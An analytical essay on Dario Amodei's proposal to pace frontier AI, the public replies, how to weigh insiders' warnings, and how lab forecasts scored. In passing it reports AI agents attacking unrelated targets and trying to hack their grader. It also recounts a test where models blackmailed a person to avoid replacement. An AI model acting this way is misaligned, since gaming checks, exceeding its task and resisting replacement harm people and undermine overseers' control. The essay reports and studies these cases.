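In early 2026, Amodei still called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. He gives two reasons for changing his mind since then. One is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this and doesn't show how he arrived at the dates.

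His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | Give outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democratic countries | Agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress |
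| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Seek agreement as far as possible, with ways to verify that everyone complies |

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. Evaluators would not slow AI development by themselves, but no agreement on speed will last if companies can't tell whether the others are keeping to it. Under the "pacing" Amodei described, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

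He had previously argued that authoritarian states would keep going if democracies slowed down, and he only partly overcomes that objection in the essay. He wants to preserve the American lead, so unless China joins them, the democracies could slow down only as much as that lead allows.

### The replies

Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported both reactions the same day. Altman's reply was more valuable because it included a promise that people can check, whereas Musk made no commitment on his company's behalf.

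President Trump rejected the idea during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage and blaming unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had. In *Dario Is Right*, which recounts these events, Grech (2026) complained three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the proposal since the president attacked it. Both men's companies depend on the government's goodwill, and their silence shows how little an executive's agreement may mean when it becomes risky, though it doesn't prove that they had changed their minds.

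Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics who has long analyzed chief executives' manifestos, objected to the argument coming from Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's share offering. Karpf also criticized Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. A company that dislikes METR's findings can ignore them and put up with the embarrassment, because METR can't punish anyone.

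### Could Anthropic slow down by itself?

If Amodei thinks AI is advancing too fast, Anthropic could slow its own work. His defenders reply that competitors would overtake it. Axios had described the labs' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma. Two labs may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If one slows, the other can take its customers by racing, and if one races, the other will lose ground unless it races too.

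Arithmetic partly supports this reply. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops. If the rival keeps its speed, it will catch up in three months and then move ahead, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by three months at most. If a company in second place stops, the delay is zero.

That calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what Anthropic does. Amodei doubts this. He argues that a responsible company can start a "race to the top" by setting standards that others copy, and that this works better when the company is ahead. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that eased off might gain the world somewhat more than three months, because its rivals would feel less pressure to hurry.

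The dilemma also excuses keeping up with competitors more than it excuses pulling ahead of them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin made in October of what Anthropic had been doing while it spoke of caution. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design the company's own chips, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Calvin also noted that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework had dropped the company's promises to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control.

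Amodei replied at length. He said the chips and computing deals were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the company needed flexibility in its framework. He admitted to mistakes elsewhere on the list. He also gave his own list of costly choices, including supporting California's SB 53, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

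Those choices cost Anthropic money, but most of them made its AI safer or harder to misuse without slowing progress. The date of the computing deals is also weak evidence, since a company can revise its plans after its chief executive changes his mind. The dropped promises are harder to judge. If Anthropic would achieve little by stopping on its own, promising to stop would do little to slow the field, but the promises did give outsiders a stated condition under which it would stop. Amodei says the company would still stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

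Anthropic could slow down somewhat on its own, and should at least explain why it doesn't use part of its lead to do so, but the larger gains depend on other companies. Altman could easily match the promise on evaluators, because each company can carry it out separately. An agreement to limit the speed of research is much harder, since competitors who jointly hold back may break antitrust law, and Amodei says they would need the government's help. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei was also proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while still rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

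Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even that would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. American companies may be able to gain much of the time they need among themselves if Amodei is right that a year or two of extra alignment work would greatly reduce the danger. But if Lifland is right, a slowdown by all the American labs together would face the same problem that Anthropic says it faces alone.

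## Why listeners believe or discount an insider

Very few readers can check whether Amodei or Lifland is right about how much time alignment needs, so they judge the speaker. They look at what the speaker gave up, what the speaker owns, and who gains if the public believes the warning. All of that is relevant, but readers can easily give one dramatic case too much weight, or treat a motive for giving the warning as proof that it is wrong.

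### One resignation among 5,000 employees

A warning should move a listener only as far as it is likelier to occur if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses this with odds:

*odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is serious ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, people would have heard the warning just as often either way, so they learn nothing from it.

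Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that any given lab employee has a 0.001 chance of resigning in alarm this year if the danger is serious, and a 0.0002 chance if it is not. With these invented numbers, such a resignation is five times as likely if the danger is serious. If the listener has one particular employee in mind, such as an old classmate, and that person resigns in alarm, the odds become 5 to 9 and the listener's estimate rises to about 36 per cent.

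Reporters write about whoever resigns, and nobody had picked out Jacob Coxon in advance. A lab might have 5,000 staff, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm if the danger is serious and a 1 in 5,000 chance if it is not. The chance that at least one of them resigns in alarm is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99 per cent, if the danger is serious, and 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, if it is not. The first figure is only about 1.6 times the second, so a listener who put the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, and learns just that someone resigned in alarm, should raise it to about 15 per cent.

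The number of resignations is far more informative. With these probabilities, an average of about five people will resign if the danger is serious and about one if it is not.

| What the listener learns about the 5,000 employees | Estimate that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| At least one resigned in alarm, total unknown | 15% |
| None did | 0.2% |
| Exactly one did | 1% |
| Exactly two did | 5% |
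| Exactly three did | 20% |
| Exactly four did | 56% |
| Exactly five did | 86% |

A listener who knows that one person resigned and the other 4,999 did not should become less worried, because a lab of that size would have about one resignation if nothing much were wrong.

The table assumes that employees decide independently, which they don't. Coxon talked to many colleagues before he left, and a post with more than 170 million views may encourage the next person to write one. Five resignations from one circle of friends may be little stronger evidence than one. Nobody knows the true probabilities either, so the percentages are no guide to the actual danger. But the example shows why Kokotajlo's count of how many AGI safety staff had left OpenAI deserves more attention than the most widely read post of the month.

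Listeners can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who became more worried after learning about the Hugging Face attack shouldn't grow more worried each time an insider cites it.

### What a sacrifice proves

The likelihood ratio depends on how often people raise false alarms. Suppose that half of the 0.0002 chance of a false alarm comes from people who want attention and half from people who are sincere but wrong. If having to resign deters all the attention-seekers and none of the sincere people, that chance halves. The likelihood ratio rises to 10, and the classmate's resignation raises the estimate to about 53 per cent.

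Forfeiting shares, as Coxon did, is a costly signal, meaning that an insincere person would seldom do it. But once the sacrifice is large enough to deter attention-seekers, a larger one gives listeners no more reason to believe the claim, because people who are sincerely mistaken would make it too. Some people have given away their savings because they sincerely believed a prediction that the world was about to end.

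A conflict of interest makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an executive would warn the public with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were serious and 60 per cent if it were not. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious, so it should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. A critic who concludes that the danger is imaginary because the executive owns shares is treating weak evidence for the danger as evidence against it.

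How much to discount a claim also depends on whether the insider's stake affects it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund profits when investors expect powerful AI soon, so listeners have more reason to discount his timelines than his earlier complaint about OpenAI's security.

Companies make sacrifices too. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's conduct in October 2026, Amodei's list of the company's sacrifices also included a clash with the Pentagon and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the listed choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A choice the company had to make anyway gives listeners little reason to believe it. A company that presents itself as the careful one may also recover some of what it gives up by attracting customers and recruits, which an engineer who quits and forfeits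 unvested shares can't do.

### The charge that fear is good for business

People most often discount insiders' warnings because the warnings seem to help the company. Saying that a product might kill everyone implies that it is enormously powerful, so a customer may conclude that it can handle routine work such as bookkeeping.

Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. If a law required audits and a safety team that together cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If officials decide that only a few careful companies should build the most capable models, they may shut everyone else out. People who suspect this call it regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

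Insiders' warnings can serve their company's interests without anyone lying. A company could employ hundreds of people who are sincerely frightened and let them talk because it is useful, while discouraging staff with less convenient complaints. Evidence that a particular speaker is sincere doesn't rule this out.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark's post of his essay on "appropriate fear". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described Sacks's reply as the latest sign of a frustration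 that had been growing for months.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Amodei rebutted the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Clark's reply may have been good politics, but agreeing with a government about most things doesn't rule out profiting from fear.

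Sacks also had a stake, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in start-ups that would have to pay to comply with regulation. His accusation deserves the same kind of discount as Clark's warning, and it only partly fits the facts. The main duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, fall on large developers such as Anthropic, so the law is poorly suited to hurting start-ups.

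A year later, a draft bill that Anthropic had sent to members of Congress leaked, giving critics a different reason for suspicion. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. If he read it correctly, Anthropic was protecting itself from regulators, including the state regulators whom Sacks had accused it of stirring up. That would be a good reason to distrust the company's lobbying, but it is little evidence that the company invented the danger in order to be regulated.

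Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives the fullest rebuttal in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He also addresses the suspicion that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. He argues that experts with no ties to the AI companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

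Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Clearly, researchers can be worried about AI without having a financial stake in a lab. His claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" is harder to defend, since the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth than the lab researchers. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until the month he began his warnings.

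His evidence about Amodei is better. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

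So Amodei did not make up his fear to sell shares in a company he founded years later. Alexander calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", but this evidence doesn't rule out the subtler one, in which the company chooses which of its people's sincere beliefs to publicise.

Anthropic sometimes designs its research with an audience in mind. In one well-known test, its researchers put AI models in a fictional office where they could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and some of them did. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models' behaviour was real, but researchers who look for a shocking scenario will probably find one whether the danger is large or small, just as a lab with 5,000 employees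 will probably produce one alarmed resignation. How often models misbehave across many ordinary tasks is better evidence, though it is harder to explain to policymakers.

### What Anthropic told investors

If talking about extinction helps a company sell shares, the company should do it most when it is selling them. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is therefore a useful test of this claim.

Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 335 pages, about 100 of them on risks, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone other than investors,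 and proposed that AI companies write a second prospectus for the public.

Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus mainly to protect the company from lawsuits, so its length proves little, but its emphasis is more revealing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic was advertising the power of its technology and saying very little about extinction, which doesn't fit the view that warnings of extinction are advertising. The filing also warned of a political backlash, as Stanciuc reported, which suggests that talking about danger can hurt the company. In September, City AM had presented the staff's warnings as a nuisance for the offering in its headline, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

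A claim to be unusually careful is much easier to sell. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that on 19 November, before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, Amodei said an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. The company raised $81.3 billion in the offering. Customers who are nervous about AI may well prefer a supplier that seems nervous too, so the danger helps Anthropic commercially as long as people believe Anthropic is the one handling it well.

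*MIT Technology Review* questioned this story on the day Anthropic made its filing public. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the article described Anthropic's messaging as an expert attempt to control how people see the company. Its examples included Clark's lecture to the IMF and a speech at the Vatican in which co-founder Chris Olah told Pope Leo XIV that the company had found internal states in its models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief. The magazine noted that many researchers would scoff at the suggestion that software has anything like human experience. It argued that the stories Anthropic tells about itself should help the public decide whether to let the company regulate itself or demand that outside testers get access on their own terms.

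Olah may be right about what his team found, but the pope couldn't check it. The magazine's suggestion about testers is useful because testers could produce evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Anthropic.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement attacking the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's complaint that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". These critics accept Anthropic's warning but object to the reassurance that comes with it.

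### The charge that insiders say too little

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the leaders of AI companies understate the danger. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he gives the example of a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei talked about Coxon instead, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disowned that account almost immediately. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was calling the chance that things go wrong "not all that high".

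Anthropic's head of alignment science had put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent that same month. A 10 per cent chance of rain is "not all that high", but nobody would board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. Soares argues that leaders who accept such a risk because they can't stop the race have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change it. On that view, a chief executive who believes the warning should answer "yes" and then explain what governments should do.

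One clip chosen by an opponent is weak evidence, and Amodei has published long essays that are far from soothing. But the incentives Soares describes are real. An executive who frightens the public may lose customers, recruits and the goodwill of a government that has called the idea a conspiracy. A researcher who is too blunt may lose unvested shares or a place in the meeting where managers decide on a release. Carlsmith and Karnofsky joined Anthropic partly for such influence, and people who value it have a good reason to soften what they say.

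Understatement is harder to detect than exaggeration because nobody can quote what an insider left out. The best clue is a difference in what the same people tell different audiences. Coxon reported that senior people express more fear in private than to the press, and the contrast between Anthropic's essays and its prospectus also suggests understatement.

An executive who wants to please investors may overstate how soon AI will transform the economy and also understate how likely it is to end in disaster. A listener who assumes the executive exaggerates everything will then revise the risk of disaster down when it should go up.

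### What researchers know about trust

Few people calculate likelihood ratios when they read the news. Psychologists and survey researchers have measured some of the things that affect their trust.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how US adults rated groups of scientists on 13 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania collected the ratings from nationally representative panels. The ratings below of AI scientists and scientists in general come from 1,716 people in February 2025, and those of climate scientists from 1,538 people in November 2023. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable.

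| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lowest on all four. They lost much less on competence than on trustworthiness, so the public seems to think they know their subject but is less sure of their motives. In the 2024 round, 23 per cent of respondents agreed that AI scientists provide unbiased conclusions in their area and 38 per cent disagreed, according to Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*.

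Political divisions over AI scientists were small. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher overall than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. In early 2025, people on both sides could therefore be open to a warning about AI. That may have changed since President Trump took a side.

The survey asked about "AI scientists", and some respondents may have pictured a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI. It also didn't show respondents a warning. People who already think AI research has unintended consequences might readily believe a scientist who agrees with them, even if they distrust AI scientists in general.

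An experiment about climate scientists comes closer to the insider's situation. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes six versions of the post, ranging from a plain report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for a specific policy.

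Wilson was about as credible when he called for action on climate change or limits on coal plant emissions as when he reported a finding. He lost credibility only when he argued for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors added that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner warned in a commentary that the team's 2017 study was no "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

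The result suggests that an AI researcher can probably ask for regulation without losing much trust, and that an unpopular request loses more trust than a popular one. It is much weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because Wilson didn't work for a company that sold coal and nobody could accuse him of making his employer's product sound impressive. Kotcher's team also used the same speaker throughout. To find out how much a lab job matters, researchers would have to show different groups the same warning from an employee with shares, an employee who had given them up, or a professor.

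Insiders who doubt their own forecasts may also worry that people will stop listening if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

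| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague wording | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. Vague wording reduced trust in the number in both experiments, but reduced trust in the writers only in the first. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number, with no effect on trust in its source.

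This is a modest argument for writers on AI to give a probability or a range of dates instead of "soon" or "could". But these studies concerned present facts that someone could in principle count. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish such facts from forecasts, and note that people tend to dislike uncertainty about the future when they have to make decisions. The ranges were also narrow. The one for unemployment extended about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, whereas Kokotajlo's range for AGI spans more than two decades. A reader might trust a statistician who gives a narrow range and still doubt that a range of decades is useful.

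### Trust earned on ordinary weeks

An insider can also earn trust without a dramatic sacrifice. Willison usually distrusts grand predictions from labs, but in March 2025 he took Clark "more seriously than many other sources" because of Import AI.

By then, Clark had spent more than eight years summarizing other people's papers and linking to each one. Readers who doubted a summary could check it against the paper. Most never did, but some subscribers were experts, who would have stopped reading if he had regularly misdescribed research. No single issue required much sacrifice, but together they give Clark a reputation that he would damage by making things up, so readers have some reason to think he wouldn't. Someone who joins X on the day they resign hasn't built that kind of record with readers, whatever they gave up.

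Willison's reasoning is weaker when applied to Clark's forecasts, however. The newsletter is good evidence that Clark is honest and reads carefully, and it makes deliberate hype less likely. But summarising a paper takes different skills from predicting when AI will reach a given level. Readers can check a summary in an afternoon, while they have to wait until the predicted date to know whether a forecast was right.

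## How often the forecasts came true

Several forecasts by people who build AI can now be checked because their dates have passed. Dario Amodei expected AI to take over coding sooner than it did. Most published forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were too low.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to something that fails to happen scores 0.9², or 0.81, and one who gives it 60 per cent scores 0.36. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average than that would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

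Squaring the gap penalises exaggeration. Suppose a researcher privately thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says so. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30, because the researcher will be completely wrong three times in ten. Expecting to be scored therefore gives people a reason to state what they believe, but hardly anyone scores insiders, and a claim of certainty makes a better headline.

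A single score is weak evidence of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them happen, and checking this takes dozens of forecasts. Vague forecasts, such as Jacob Coxon's warning that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027, can't be scored at all because they give no probability to compare with the outcome.

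Survival would do little to show whether a low estimate of extinction risk was right. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. If humanity survives to 2036, a forecast of exactly 10 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.01 and a sceptic's forecast of 0.1 per cent will score 0.000001, both close to a perfect 0. Survival was 90 per cent likely on the first forecast and 99.9 per cent likely on the second, so it would favour the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Readers have to judge such an estimate by the nearer-term claims behind it, such as how soon AI will automate AI research.

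Successful forecasts that people remember are poor evidence too. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", and four years later Astral Codex Ten said that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is impressive for such a detailed forecast, but people still talk about it because it went well. Journalists will interview the people whose forecasts came true, but if 200 people each publish a bold forecast with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck.

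A full list of someone's forecasts is better evidence than a selection. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even for a complete record, the hit rate doesn't measure calibration, because 48 per cent is very poor for forecasts the forecaster called nearly certain and very good for long shots.

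### Amodei's forecast about code

The table shows how four dated statements by lab leaders stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90 per cent of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Clark: AI matches Nobel Prize winners | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due; the verdict will depend on the definition |
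| OpenAI: an automated research "intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Disputable |
| OpenAI: a true automated researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Amodei made the first forecast on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. The twelve-month statement can't be scored because it says only "may". Fortune (2025) reported the three-to-six-month statement as 90 per cent of "all the code produced", and its photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month one.

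The six-month period ended in September. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how the prediction had held up, and it gave the prediction an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code, and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production.

Amodei defended himself by narrowing the claim. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 per cent of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

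Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked that narrower version, using public remarks and private conversations with staff. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into a shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and deleted, would bring the company's total closer to 90 per cent, but few people who heard the forecast would have understood it that way.

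Redwood Research took Amodei's "three to six months" to imply about a 65 per cent chance that the forecast would come true within six months. On that reading his Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving it a 50 per cent chance. The post's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, guessed that they had beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", the unit of a scoring rule based on logarithms. A one-bit lead means having given twice as much probability to what happened.

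Later figures differ by source. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. In June, Anthropic's official figure was "more than 80 per cent" of the code added to its codebase. The two figures may measure different things, but they are hard to reconcile, and the official one doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached 90 per cent even fifteen months after the forecast.

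Other companies were further behind. AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article noted that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Developers surveyed by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they committed in 2025. The newest edition of the survey, *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, puts AI's share at 65 per cent.

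Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post from a year after the forecast, was more generous, accepting that AI might by then be writing at least 90 per cent of new lines of code. But it called Amodei's remarks too "facile", because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If a team still writes 1,000 lines by hand and AI adds 9,000 lines of small tools, AI has written 90 per cent of the code without replacing any of the team's work. Redwood Research likewise guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 per cent of the code.

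Amodei predicted the direction correctly, but his date was off by several months at his own company and by much more elsewhere. That is a reasonable error for such a specific forecast. Calling the forecast "absolutely true" afterwards was worse, since he could have looked up the number. Redwood Research concluded that readers should put little trust in his offhand statements but can trust precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents, where more people check for errors.

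### Nobel Prize winners and research interns

Also in March 2025, Jack Clark forecast that "in late 2026, or early 2027" companies would build AI with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners. In the rest of the description, which Willison reproduced, the systems would also navigate computer interfaces, reason by themselves about complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots.

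That same week, Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a later forecast. He said, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel winners "across a whole bunch of fields" were two, three or "maybe four years" away. His window runs from March 2027, about when Clark's ends, to 2029. Readers could therefore come away with different years for "Anthropic's forecast", depending on which of the two they relied on.

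Parts of Clark's description already fit. AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best people in the field, in runs lasting days. The physical part fits much less well. Clark's own newsletter covered an automated laboratory where the best model passed fewer than half the tasks. People will argue most about the words "match or exceed", because a model may beat a laureate at solving a problem it is given and still be unable to do the work that won the prize, which often included noticing that the problem existed.

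In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said the underlying exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he doubted he would have predicted how far ahead code would get. An error of a year or two covers most of the range in a forecast of two to four years.

On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely to meet them. The warning was useful because readers often mistake goals for predictions.

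OpenAI's September deadline for an AI research intern has passed, and whether the company met it depends on what counts as an intern. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites figures that OpenAI published in September. The heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That spending suggests the agents are useful, but it doesn't show whether they could take a vague question from a supervisor and return two weeks later with a sound answer, as many people would expect of a research intern. Altman named no test, so OpenAI and its critics can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it succeeded.

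### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

The AI Futures Project filled its *AI 2027* scenario with numbers so that people could check them. In February 2026, it graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

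| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The revenue forecast came true. The forecast for the software test was clearly wrong. Scores started at 72 per cent and rose by 2.5 points, when the forecasters had expected 13. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, and lowered their estimate of the starting point.

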